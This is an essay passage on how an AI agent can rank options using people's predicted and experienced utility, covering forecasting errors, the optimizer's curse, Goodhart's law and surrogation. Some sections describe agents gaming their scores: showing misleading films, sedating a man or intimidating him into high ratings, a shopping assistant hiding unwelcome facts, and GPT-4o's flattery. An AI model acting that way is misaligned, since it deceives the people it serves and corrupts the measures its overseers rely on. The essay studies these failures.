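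The condition is still demanding, because the information includes how far off similar past predictions were and the predictions for the other options. If the agent could use either to improve a prediction, the condition fails. It must also hold for every action open to the agent, including actions that would change what people predict.

### Errors that reverse a ranking and errors that don't

A prediction is the true value of an option (the experienced utility it would actually produce) plus an error, e. For two options A and B,

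P_A − P_B = (X_A − X_B) + (e_A − e_B)

An error that shifts the predicted utility of both options by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. The ranking reverses only if the errors favour the worse option by more than the true difference between the two. In the table, the true value of the flat is 5 and that of the care home is 7, so the errors would have to favour the flat by more than 2.

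| Error | Predicted value of the flat | Predicted value of the care home | Does the agent choose correctly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 2 too high | 7 | 9 | Yes |
| Only the flat too high, by 3 | 8 | 7 | No |
| Both doubled | 10 | 14 | Yes |
| Both doubled, and the care home has a cost of 3 that the agent measures correctly | 10 | 14 − 3 = 11 | No, because 7 − 3 = 4 is less than 5 |

In the last row, the care home is more expensive, and the agent knows from other tenants' reports that spending the extra money on repairs would add 3 points of experience. Doubling inflates the imagined benefits but not the 3 points lost by forgoing repairs. People tend to overestimate how much events will affect them, so an agent that weighs predicted benefits against measured losses will probably spend too much on things whose benefits people have to imagine.

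A constant prediction error can still lead the agent to choose the worse option, because one of the options often involves no prediction. If the man rates his present home at 6, and every forecast of a new home is 2 points too high, the agent will score a home worth 5 at 7 and move him somewhere worse. A similar problem arises when the agent adds up utility over periods of different lengths. Suppose a fortnight's holiday averages 0.2 points a day above neutral and a week's holiday averages 0.6. Their totals are 2.8 and 4.2, so the week is better. If people overestimate every holiday by half a point a day, the predicted totals are 9.8 and 7.7, and the agent chooses the fortnight because the daily error is added 14 times instead of 7.

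Doubling every value preserves the order of both sure outcomes and gambles, because it doubles the averages too. Other distortions can preserve the order of sure outcomes but reverse choices under uncertainty. Suppose people predict the square of each true value. A sure 5 is better on average than an even chance of 8 or 0, which averages 4. But the agent compares 25 with (64 + 0) / 2 = 32 and takes the gamble.

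### Utilities elicited through gambles

A scale built from people's choices between gambles can be bent in this way even when everyone predicts perfectly. To build one, a decision theorist might set a woman's worst outcome at 0 and her best at 1, then look for the gamble between them that she finds exactly as good as some middling outcome. If that gamble gives a 0.7 chance of the best and a 0.3 chance of the worst, the middling outcome has a utility of 0.7. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet certain consistency conditions has such a scale and always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility on it.

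The economist John Harsanyi built a theory of social welfare on their result in two papers, published in 1953 and 1955 (Mongin and Pivato, 2018, *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty*). His aggregation theorem concerns the members of a society and someone who ranks options on their behalf. If they all have consistent preferences between gambles, and the person ranking is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, the society's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Harsanyi saw this as an argument for utilitarianism. It would also give the designer of an ethical goal function a reason to add up people's scores.

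Amartya Sen and the economist John Weymark object that Harsanyi has not shown that the numbers in the sum measure well-being. Suppose two tenants, Ruth and Sam, would both feel 0 in a damp basement, 5 in an ordinary flat and 10 in a house with a garden, and both know this. Ruth is cautious and would swap the flat for a gamble between the house and the basement only if the chance of getting the house were at least 0.8. Sam would accept a chance of 0.5.

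| | Ruth | Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of the basement | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of the flat | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Utility of the house | 1 | 1 |
| Gain from moving from basement to flat | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Gain from moving from flat to house | 0.2 | 0.5 |

If both live in basements and a flat falls vacant, an agent that adds up these utilities will give it to Ruth, but if both live in flats and a house falls vacant, it will give the house to Sam. Either move would improve the experience of whoever made it by 5 points, and neither involves a gamble, so only their attitudes to risk decide who gets the home. Utilities derived from gambles about health have the same fault. A patient who would accept at most a 5% risk of death to be cured values her condition at 0.95, whether she refuses a higher risk because she hardly minds the illness or because she is terrified of dying.

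In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) explains that the objection treats von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory as ordinal, meaning that it represents only the order of a person's preferences, whereas utilitarianism requires a measure of how much better one outcome is than another. He considers replies based on the formal theory of measurement. One, by John Broome and Mathias Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but he doesn't think it rescues Harsanyi's conclusion.

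*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* defends Harsanyi by questioning Sen and Weymark's assumption that "well-being" already refers to a definite quantity, which preferences over gambles might fail to measure. If the word never had such a precise meaning, there is no independent quantity to mismeasure, and a utilitarian may use those preferences to define the scale of well-being.

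That is a reasonable defence of using gambles to measure welfare in general, but it helps much less with measuring experience. Anyone who accepts all four of Kahneman and colleagues' axioms can already measure experience without gambles, using the area under the curve of instant utility, and by that measure Ruth and Sam gain equally. A designer who accepts only the first three hasn't yet settled how much worse a pain of 8 is than a pain of 4, and might try to find out by offering people gambles between pains. Their answers would again depend partly on how much they dislike risk.

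### The optimizer's curse

An agent whose predictions are right on average can still be disappointed by most of what it chooses. The option with the highest predicted utility often ranks first because the agent overestimated it. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

In the simplest case, several homes all have a true value of 0, and the errors in the predictions average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of three predictions will average about 0.85, so an agent that picks the home with the highest prediction will on average get one worth about 0.85 less than predicted. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook passage that gives the figure for thirty homes as about 2.

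The disappointment shrinks when some options really are better than others, because the agent is then more likely to choose them for their true value. In Smith and Winkler's (2007) corrected simulation, an agent choosing among three options whose true values are one standard deviation of error apart picks the best one 73% of the time. Its average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 they first reported. When the gaps are three times as wide, the agent picks the best option 98% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.07.

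Suppose instead that ten homes differ in quality about as much as the predictions err. True values and errors are independent, and both follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1).

1. Each prediction is the sum of a true value and an error, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2 and its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41.
2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.54. The highest prediction therefore averages 1.54 × 1.41, or about 2.18.
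3. True value and error enter the sum in exactly the same way, so on average each accounts for half of any given prediction. The chosen home's true value averages about 1.09, and the other 1.09 is error.

The agent expects 2.18 but gets 1.09, which is still much better than the 0 it would average by choosing at random. Even with perfect knowledge, it would average only 1.54.

The predictions in this example are unbiased in the usual sense, because for homes of any given quality they average out to that quality. But substituting them for the true values is harmless only if, among homes with any given prediction, the true values average out to that prediction. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's point that a decision-maker knows the estimates but not the true values, and should therefore use averages that take the estimates as given.

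Their remedy is to move each prediction towards the prior mean, which is what one would expect of such an option before seeing any prediction for it:

corrected prediction = m + r × (prediction − m)

Here m is the prior mean and r is the reliability of the prediction. If σ_t is the standard deviation of the true values and σ_e that of the errors,

r = 1 / (1 + (σ_e / σ_t)²)

For the ten homes, m is 0 and r is 1/2, so the correction reduces the winning prediction from 2.18 to 1.09. If the distributions are normal and m and r are correct, the corrected prediction equals E[X_a | I], and the agent can safely maximise it.

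In that example the correction doesn't change the choice, because it shrinks all ten predictions in the same proportion. It can change the choice when some predictions are more reliable than others. Suppose the homes on offer average 5. The elderly man predicts 10 for a flat in his own street, which he knows well, and 12 for a cottage by the sea, where he once spent a sunny weekend. If the reliability is 0.9 for the flat and 0.4 for the cottage, the corrected predictions are

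flat: 5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9.5

cottage: 5 + 0.4 × (12 − 5) = 7.8

and the flat comes out ahead.

The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated this kind of comparison with charities. Fifteen had well-evidenced estimates and fifteen had speculative estimates with errors four times as large, but the two groups were equally effective on average. A donor who went by the raw estimates would pick a speculative charity 93% of the time, usually wrongly, and would save only about half as many lives as a donor who ignored the speculative charities. The correction multiplied the well-evidenced estimates by 0.8 and the speculative ones by 0.2. With it, the share of cases in which the donor chose correctly between the best-looking charity of each kind rose from 30% to about 75%.

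Outside a simulation, somebody has to supply m and r. If seaside cottages really average 8 for people like the man, the cottage's corrected prediction is 8 + 0.4 × (12 − 8) = 9.6, and it narrowly beats the flat. Titotal points out that nobody observes the true values directly, so it is hard to tell how much of the spread in the estimates is error. Errors may also be correlated, which weakens the curse, so a designer who assumes they are independent will correct too much. Partly because of these difficulties, the charity evaluator GiveWell makes no explicit correction. It does multiply the estimated benefits of deworming by 0.13, because nearly all the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment.

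The worst case is one in which the agent doesn't know which predictions are unreliable. A forum discussion of *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites work by Denrell and Liu on how the top-scoring option can then predictably be the wrong one. Suppose true values have a standard deviation of 1, and half of all forecasters are careful, with errors of 0.5, while the other half are careless, with errors of 4. A prediction of 2 could easily come from either kind, and the expected true value behind it is about 0.79. A prediction of 4 almost certainly comes from a careless forecaster, and the expected true value is only about 0.26. Between 2 and 4, a higher prediction is therefore a reason to expect less. (Well above 4, nearly every prediction is careless, and the expected true value slowly rises again.)

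Even where the correction leaves the choice alone, a society that checks its agent's results needs it. If the agent housed many tenants, each time choosing the best-looking of ten such homes, their reports would average 1.09 where it had promised 2.18, and the society might conclude that people's forecasts were biased when they weren't. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which studies the same problem in randomised experiments, treats picking the best option and estimating how good the chosen one is as separate aims, and finds that the best correction depends on the aim. (The curse cannot explain the forecasting errors in the studies of elections or bereavement, because nobody had selected those events for their high predictions.)

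### What the predictions leave out

An agent choosing among ten existing homes can do only limited harm. If it designs homes or arranges a tenant's whole day, it searches through many more possibilities, and some will score well for reasons unrelated to how people will feel. AI safety researchers treat this as an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how high scores usually go with real quality at first, but strong optimisation leads to unusual cases that the measure's designers had hardly considered, where high scores no longer indicate quality.

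Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out an early mathematical version in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, but the agent's objective includes only some of them. Their example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares can add up to at most 100. Because diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the designers have the system maximise revenue plus engagement. The table uses invented starting values and assumes that no attribute can fall below 0.

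| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3.0 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Partway | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises throughout, while utility rises a little and then falls below where it began. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum, because as long as any of it is left, the agent can trade some for more of what the objective includes. They also show that the loss of utility has no limit if resources are too scarce for gains in some attributes to make up for ever larger losses in another, and the neglected attribute can fall far enough.

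People leave things out when they predict how much they will like something. Someone imagining a new home thinks of the view, the kitchen and the size of the rooms, but rarely of noise from the lift or how often the staff change. If an agent with a fixed budget builds homes to maximise these predictions, it will spend more on kitchens and less on lifts. The first few homes may well be better than the old ones, since kitchens matter too, but later ones will get worse to live in while their predicted utility keeps rising.

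The theorem doesn't apply to every omission from the objective. If a good view also brings quiet, maximising the view will provide both. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also find that the agent can remain useful if people revise its objective at intervals as the state of the world changes, or if the objective limits side effects on everything it doesn't mention. This supports Aliman and Kester's proposal to renew a goal function regularly, provided that someone notices omissions such as the noisy lifts before the next renewal.

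Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how bad things can get when an agent is extremely capable. They compare a robot that acts at random with a superintelligent robot that pursues a randomly chosen goal with full knowledge of how the world works. The first falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second would rearrange the world to suit its goal, and almost any such rearrangement would be terrible for people. Marklund and colleagues call an outcome catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between these two levels.

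They then consider an agent that maximises a proxy containing only some of the information about what people want. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe would require the designer to supply more information than is practical. The result covers proxies learned from human choices, where each choice between two options supplies at most one bit. Making the agent less capable by the right amount averts the catastrophe and produces something valuable, much like stopping partway down the table above.

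Marklund and colleagues' result assumes a fixed objective that depends only on outcomes, such as a total of predicted utilities. Aliman and Kester's function, as written, also scores the action, so the result doesn't cover it, though that doesn't prove it safe. The result also assumes that the agent knows enough about the world, and has enough power over it, to bring about something extreme. An agent that can only offer a flat or a room in a care home lacks both that knowledge and that power, even if its predictions leave something out.

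### Persuading people or tampering with their feelings

If the score is the man's own prediction, the agent can raise it by changing what he expects without improving the care home. Suppose he predicts 5 for the home and would experience 5. Better meals and a room facing the garden might raise both figures to 6, but they would cost money. Showing him a film of the garden in June would cost almost nothing and might raise his prediction to 8, but his experience would still be 5. The film therefore gets the higher score. A system that tries out different films and keeps whichever raises predictions most will end up with a misleading one, even if nobody intends to deceive him.

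The proof at the start of this section doesn't cover this case, because the man's prediction now depends on what the agent does. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) discuss the broader phenomenon of performativity, in which a system changes the people or surroundings that supply its data, as when recommendations alter what users want to watch. The effect grows with the system's power. They leave performativity out of their formal argument because they consider the results so far too preliminary.

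An agent that maximises its own best estimate of what the man will experience has no reason to show the film, since it can recognise that the film won't improve the meals. But it has to learn to make such estimates, and the natural way to teach it is to score it on measured experience. That gives it a reason to improve people's lives, but also to tamper with the measurement.

The agent could tamper with feelings or with reports. A drug that keeps the man mildly euphoric does raise his instant utility, so a hedonist can object only to its later effects or its effects on other people. Letting him think he will lose his room if he complains raises his ratings but makes him feel worse. An agent may have no way to learn the difference, because good feelings and high ratings occur together as long as nobody has interfered with the reports it learns from. An agent that aims at the ratings will fit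 those reports as well as one that aims at the feelings.

Other measures of utility are open to their own kinds of manipulation.

| What the score is based on | A cheap way to raise it without improving the man's life | What would expose this |
|---|---|---|
| His predictions | Show him the garden in June and not in January | His ratings after he moves |
| His choices | Make the other home tedious to apply for | Offering both homes on equal terms |
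| His ratings of the moment | Prompt him just after lunch | Prompts at random times, sent by somebody else |
| Brain recordings | Find a drug that changes the signal but not the mood | His own ratings |
| His memories | Arrange a treat just before the yearly survey | Ratings from the rest of the year |

The two main measures can also reward an agent for moving the man's expectations in opposite directions. An agent scored on his predictions gains if he expects a great deal. In Baucells and Bellezza's model, high expectations make the event less enjoyable, so an agent scored only from moving day onward gains if he expects very little. A designer could score the agent partly on how closely his predictions match his later ratings, but the agent could then do well by keeping his days uneventful and predictable.

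Someone who keeps asking the man how he is will detect overselling, because his ratings will fall short of what he expected. If the agent instead tampers with his feelings, for example by sedating him, there will be no such shortfall. His ratings, brain recordings and perhaps memories will all indicate that he is content, and only someone who looks at how he spends his days will see that anything is wrong.

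## Can predictions be brought closer to experience?

The elderly man has never lived in a care home, so the agent could use what residents report instead of what he imagines. Psychologists call this surrogation, because someone who has had the experience stands in for someone who has not.

### Asking people who have been there

Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues tested surrogation in 2009 with five-minute speed dates. Each female student forecast how much she would enjoy meeting a man. Some women had his photograph and a profile he had written, while the others had only a rating from another woman who had met him. After forecasting, every woman saw the information she had been missing, so they all knew the same things before the date. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, the forecasts based on a stranger's rating had errors about half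 as large as those based on the profile and photograph.

In a second experiment, 88 students each wrote a story that they believed would be used to sort them into one of three personality types. Half read descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about being given each one. The other half made their prediction knowing only how one other student had felt when given the least flattering type. Everyone then received that type, whose description included sacrificing one's beliefs for the sake of contentment. Predictions based on the other student's reaction had errors 63% smaller than those based on the descriptions.

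The dating result comes from a very small sample (25 women, according to the study's abstract), and it has another possible explanation. Every woman knew the stranger's rating before the date, so the rating may have influenced how much she enjoyed it. That influence would have made the rating a more accurate predictor. An agent that consults former tenants without telling the man what they said wouldn't get this extra accuracy.

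An earlier experiment by Norwick, Gilbert and Wilson shows why another person's report can be a better basis for prediction than a description. One group received a prize, did a tedious task and reported how they felt. A second group learned that they would also get a prize and do a task. Those who knew what the prize was forecast their feelings badly, arguably because they imagined the prize and failed to anticipate the tedium. Those who knew only how someone in the first group had felt forecast accurately. The report already included the effect of the tedious task. Similarly, a resident's rating of a care home includes the effect of the noisy lift, even if nobody mentions it.

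In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert said that another person's enjoyment is a better guide "than knowing anything about the experience itself". Bownds (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, quotes the research article's more careful claim that surrogation, or relying on another person's experience, predicts better than imagination when people differ little from one another and imagine badly, and worse when the opposite is true. The research article adds that nobody knows which situation is more common in everyday life.

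Suppose residents' ratings of the care home have a standard deviation of s, and the man is a random member of the same population. If the agent uses one resident's rating as its forecast, both the resident and the man may differ from the average, so the expected squared error is s² + s² = 2s². If it averages the ratings of n residents, the expected squared error is s² × (1 + 1/n). The man's own forecast has an expected squared error of b² + e², where b is the average bias of such forecasts and e is the standard deviation of the remaining error. The results below use invented values of 1.5 for s and 1.2 for both b and e.

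| Forecast | Expected squared error | Its square root |
|---|---|---|
| One resident's rating | 2 × 2.25 = 4.50 | 2.1 |
| Average of ten residents' ratings | 1.1 × 2.25 = 2.48 | 1.6 |
| The man's own forecast | 1.44 + 1.44 = 2.88 | 1.7 |
| Average of a very large number of residents' ratings | 2.25 | 1.5 |

Here a single stranger does worse than the man, and ten strangers do slightly better. Asking more than ten helps very little, because the man still differs from the average.

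The agent can do better by combining the residents' ratings, which correct for errors people generally make, with the man's forecast, which reflects what is particular to him. If it has earlier tenants' forecasts as well as their later ratings, it can learn that forecasts for the care home are typically 1.2 too low, and add 1.2 to the man's. It can then move the result part of the way towards the residents' average, using the same formula that corrects for the optimizer's curse. If his remaining error is unrelated to how he would actually feel, the best reliability is 1 / (1 + (1.2/1.5)²) = 0.61, and the expected squared error falls to 0.88.

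This uses both kinds of evidence better than people do on their own. Of the women who went on the speed dates, 75% believed that the profile would have more accurately predicted the date they had just had, and 84% said they would do better with a profile next time. According to a National Science Foundation grant summary, the researchers replicated the results with a Korean sample, and also found that people expect friends' reactions to be more informative than strangers', although the two were equally useful.

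Walsh and Ayton (2009), in *My Imagination Versus Your Feelings*, examined how people predict their happiness when they have both a description of an experience and a report from people who have had it, as they usually would outside a laboratory. The 591 respondents whose answers they analysed, nearly all students, imagined learning from a doctor that they had a medical condition and predicted their happiness a year later on a scale from 1 to 9. One group read that the condition was kidney disease requiring dialysis. A second read only that ten people who had lived with the condition for at least a year reported an average happiness of 6.5. A third read both.

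Respondents who had only the patients' rating made the highest predictions, and those who had only the description made the lowest. The group with both fell in between, so the description led people to discount the rating. Even those who knew nothing about the illness predicted that they would be less happy than the patients. In later experiments, Walsh and Ayton found that changing the number of patients included in the average did not affect this adjustment.

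None of the respondents went on to develop kidney disease, so Walsh and Ayton had to treat the patients' average as the right answer. An individual may have good reasons to expect to differ from ten strangers, and students may differ from kidney patients as a group. But the respondents adjusted their predictions in the direction of the usual error about illness, so it is more likely that they distrusted the patients' reports without good reason. If the housing agent shows the man what residents report and leaves him to decide, the man will probably give those reports too little weight.

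The agent shouldn't take residents' reports at face value either. People who hated the care home may have moved out, and people who expected to hate it may never have moved in. Their absence would raise the average rating, so the man would be relying on people whom the home happened to suit.

### Sampling the future in a simulation

In *Transformative AI Governance and AI-Empowered Ethical Enhancement Through Preemptive Simulations*, Aliman and Kester hope to avoid relying on imagination or other people's reports by letting evaluators experience simulated future states of the world in the first person. They call what a researcher would measure during this experience "artificially simulated future instant utility". The simulation could be a film or an immersive audio story and later, as the technology improves, virtual or augmented reality. It would serve as a check on a goal function before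 anyone deploys the agent.

In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester give the quantity as their equation (3):

U_TotalAS(s, a, s') ≈ Σ_n ∫ I_n(t) dt

Here I_n(t) is how pleasant or unpleasant person n feels at time t during the simulation of the transition from s to s' through action a. The integral covers the whole simulation, and the sum covers everyone who takes part. The result is calculated in the same way as total utility, as an area under a curve, but for the simulation instead of the life it depicts.

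That difference matters because t is time on the simulation's clock. Suppose a six-minute film of the man's move spends four minutes on the day he leaves his flat, during which he feels −3, and two minutes on an ordinary day in the care home, during which he feels +2. Equation (3) gives

4 × (−3) + 2 × 2 = −8

If he really spent one day moving and the next thousand days living there, and felt as he does in the film, the total over those days would be −3 + 1,000 × 2 = 1,997. A film-maker who cut the moving day to one minute and gave the ordinary day five minutes would change the score from −8 to +7 without changing anything about the home. To approximate total utility, a researcher would have to weight each scene by how long that part of life lasts, which Equation (3) does not do.

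The sum also depends on who watches and from what point of view. In Fredrickson and Kahneman's experiment, students who watched a medical film of an amputation rated their own displeasure at seeing it. Those ratings are a poor measure of what the patient felt during the operation or how he lived afterwards. The man's neighbours would likewise contribute their own sadness at his leaving. Only a simulation that puts them in his place could come closer to recording an experience like his, though they would still have their own bodies and memories.

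Aliman and Kester expect simulation to provide a less biased measure than unaided prediction, but they have not tested this. *A pilot study investigating affective forecasting biases* (Loisel-Fleuriot, Fovet and colleagues, 2023) made part of this comparison. Thirty adults read and heard two-sentence descriptions of 15 pleasant, 15 neutral and 15 unpleasant scenes, and predicted how pleasant and how emotionally arousing each would be. They then watched a 20-second panoramic video of each scene, such as a beach, puppies or spiders, in a virtual reality headset. They had expected the pleasant scenes to feel more pleasant than the videos did, and the unpleasant scenes to feel worse.

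Experiencing a simulation therefore produces different numbers from imagining the event. But the participants had predicted how they would feel if the scene really happened to them, and a virtual spider can't touch anyone. The videos may have corrected an exaggerated forecast, or they may have been weaker than the real thing. Everyone also made their forecasts before watching, so they had already thought about each scene once by the time they saw it. To tell whether virtual reality makes forecasts more accurate, researchers would also need to measure how the same people feel when they meet the same situations in real life.

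### Watching an event and living with it

Even a perfectly convincing simulation is short, and the longest-running experiments with short simulations concern disability. Teachers and charities often blindfold people to let them find out what being blind is like. Silverman's *The Perils of Playing Blind* reviews the research, including two experiments she ran with Jason Gwinn and Leaf Van Boven. Some college students poured water, sorted coins and found their way around a building while blindfolded, for about half an hour in total. Students in the comparison groups did the same tasks without blindfolds, watched videos of the simulation or only heard about it.

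Afterwards, 52% of the blindfolded students rated the average blind person as less able than the average sighted person to live independently, compared with 32% of the others. The blindfolded students also thought blind people felt more fear, anger and distress from day to day. When asked to graph how they would adjust to going blind themselves, they drew a slower and less complete recovery. In *When walking a mile in their shoes hurts, doesn't help*, Lock quotes Silverman, who is blind, as saying that people start from "their own brief and relatively superficial experience" and imagine that blindness would be terrible.

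The simulation therefore made people's forecasts more pessimistic, and the forecasts were probably too pessimistic already. In a survey of 500 blind adults that Silverman cites, average life satisfaction was well above the middle of the scale. The size of the error is uncertain, because life satisfaction isn't the same as mood and people who answer surveys may be doing better than those who don't. *Crip for a day* reports a similar pattern for simulations of low vision, hearing loss and dyslexia. Participants felt more helpless and embarrassed. They also felt warmer towards disabled people, but their attitudes about interacting with them did not improve.

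Silverman's explanation is that half an hour under a blindfold resembles becoming blind, whereas most blind people have had years to learn techniques, build up support and turn their attention to other things. The students' feelings during the tasks may have been quite a good sample of someone's first half-hour without sight, but they were a bad sample of the following decades.

A longer trial reduces this problem more slowly than one might expect. Suppose the man would feel −3 on arriving in the care home and gradually recover towards +2, so that after t months his instant utility is

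u(t) = 2 − 5 × exp(−t/6)

He would average −2.6 over the first month but +1.5 over five years. If he would feel a steady 0 in the flat, a month's trial in the care home would strongly favour the flat, which is the worse choice, even though everything he felt during that month was real. An agent could correct for this if it knew how quickly other residents had settled in. It could then fit the curve using his starting point from the trial and the rate of recovery from their records, and project the rest.

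Silverman proposes that simulations should teach people the skills of living without sight and bring them into contact with blind people on equal terms. Some instructors who teach blind people to travel already train this way, with at least 400 hours of immersion before their coursework. When she wrote, no researcher had evaluated how such training affects people's beliefs, and a society could hardly give every evaluator 400 hours of training for each policy. Exercises that remind people how feelings fade, like the one Loewenstein and Ubel used, take less time. Walsh and Ayton note that exercises meant to broaden people's focus did much less than these to reduce errors about illness.

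### Drawings, animations and the point of view

The first work on ethical goal functions to compare ways of presenting the future moved away from first-person experience. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed traffic scenes to two groups of university students, recruited about a year apart. One group (103 students) saw black-and-white schematic drawings, and the other (101 students) saw three-dimensional animations on a screen. Both groups also read a short description. The students then rated, from 1 to 5, how relevant each of ten moral attributes was to what the vehicle should do.

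The format affected several ratings. When serious harm was unlikely, students who saw the animation rated the relevance of damage to the car at 3.1 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who saw the drawing. When serious harm was likely, the rating for the pedestrian's moral responsibility was 3.55 with the animation and 3.12 with the drawing. Students who watched animations also gave higher ratings to physical harm and the vulnerability of the people involved. Gros and colleagues interpret the pattern as a shift towards utilitarian judgement, with more weight on preventing harm. However, the ratings for social status also rose, and giving more weight to a pedestrian's social status does not obviously help to minimise harm.

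The animations also made some low-risk scenes look dangerous. Students recognised 60% of the scenes designed to be low-risk as such from the drawings, but only 50% from the animations. They recognised dangerous scenes about equally well in both formats. However, students more often judged the animated scenes relevant to a vehicle's decisions, in 75% of responses against 62% for the drawings.

It is unclear which feature caused the differences, because the groups were not randomly assigned and the formats differed in colour, movement, detail and depth. But two teams writing a goal function could question similar students about the same crash and end up with different weights because they presented it in different formats. The study cannot show which format brings people closer to the truth, because Gros and colleagues had no outcome to check the ratings against, whereas a forecast of feelings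 could be compared with what people later felt.

Gros and colleagues avoided virtual reality because they wanted participants to judge as impartial observers. They worried that seeing the scene through a driver's or pedestrian's eyes would draw people into that person's interests. Aliman and Kester's 2019 proposal aims at this kind of first-person experience. A designer who wants to measure how an event feels, as well as what a society approves of, needs a first-person simulation in addition to one seen from the outside.

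### Predicting well-being from data

An agent could also leave out imagination and fit a statistical model to records of how people live and how they feel. Such a model refines surrogation by giving most weight to the residents who resemble the man in age, health, income and family, rather than averaging all of them. It can also use data from thousands of people.

The main danger is mistaking differences between the people who live in a place for effects of living there. In the following invented example, the care home is better for everyone.

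| | Average mood in a flat | Average mood in the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy tenants | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Frail tenants | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Share of tenants who are healthy | 80% | 20% |
| Average over all tenants | 0.8 × 7.0 + 0.2 × 4.0 = 6.4 | 0.2 × 7.5 + 0.8 × 5.0 = 5.5 |

A model without data on frailty will predict the mood of a random tenant quite well and still recommend the flat to everyone. Adding health data fixes this case, but people also choose homes for reasons that no record contains. A high correlation between predicted and reported mood therefore doesn't prove that the model can predict which home would make a given person feel better. To test that, a designer would need data on people who were assigned to one home or the other by chance, for example through a waiting list.

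Language models can be used to predict well-being without being fitted to survey data. In *Simulating Human Well-Being with Large Language Models*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave several models written profiles of people from 64 countries and compared the predicted life satisfaction with what those people had reported. The predictions followed familiar patterns, such as higher satisfaction with better health and income, but ordinary regressions on the survey data were more accurate. The models' errors were largest for countries poorly represented in their training text.

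This pattern is awkward for a goal function that adds up welfare across a population, because the errors would not cancel out. If the predictions for one group are too high, an agent will underestimate how much help that group needs. Newer language models may predict better on average, but a designer should still check the errors for each group. The study also covered life satisfaction at only one point in time, so it does not show how well such systems would predict the effect of a change in someone's life.

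### Ratings given too early

Developers of language models already collect human judgements on a huge scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and say which is better. The developers use these comparisons to fit a reward model that scores each answer. They usually use the same kind of logit model as the traffic experiment, so the gap between two scores depends on how often people prefer one answer to the other. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

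A rating of a joke can report experience, because the rater has just read the joke and knows whether they enjoyed it. When rating advice, the rater has experienced only reading it. How good the advice is depends on what happens to someone who follows it, so an immediate rating has to include a forecast, and the advice itself influences that forecast.

Suppose the elderly man asks an assistant about the care home. A glowing answer describes the garden in June, and a frank one adds that the lift is noisy and the staff change often. If 80% of raters prefer the glowing answer after reading both, its score will be higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the same raters could see how the first winter went and 90% of them then preferred the frank answer, the glowing one would score lower by ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. The raters would apply the same standards both times but have more information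 the second time.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a training method in *RLHS: Mitigating Misalignment in RLHF with Hindsight Simulation*. In their main setting, an AI shopping assistant advises a customer who wants a product with certain features. Ordinary feedback comes from a rater who judges the assistant right after the conversation. For hindsight feedback, the rater first sees a simulated continuation in which the customer acts on the advice and may find out whether the product has what the assistant promised. During training, language models played the customers and gave the ratings. Liang and colleagues measured satisfaction separately from "true utility", which is how well the purchase served the customer's actual needs.

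Under ordinary feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true utility fell, because the assistant learned to hide or misstate what customers would not want to hear. Hindsight feedback largely prevented this. In a later study with human participants, people who used the assistant trained on hindsight feedback did better at getting what they wanted and were more satisfied. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can help even when they come from the AI system's own model of the world, because the assistant's persuasive wording no longer determines what the rater expects to happen.

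Shopping is a favourable test because a simulation can correctly show whether a television has a feature. Whether a lonely man will make friends at a care home is much harder to simulate. A rater who reads the outcome is also reacting to a description of the man's feelings, so the hindsight rating still doesn't measure experience. It removes the error about what will happen to the extent that the simulation is accurate and runs long enough, but the rater must still guess how the outcome would feel and what comes after the simulation ends.

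OpenAI ran into a version of this problem with ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, which made it excessively agreeable. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubtful plans and validated their anger. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes together probably weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in tests with a small number of users, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company also acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

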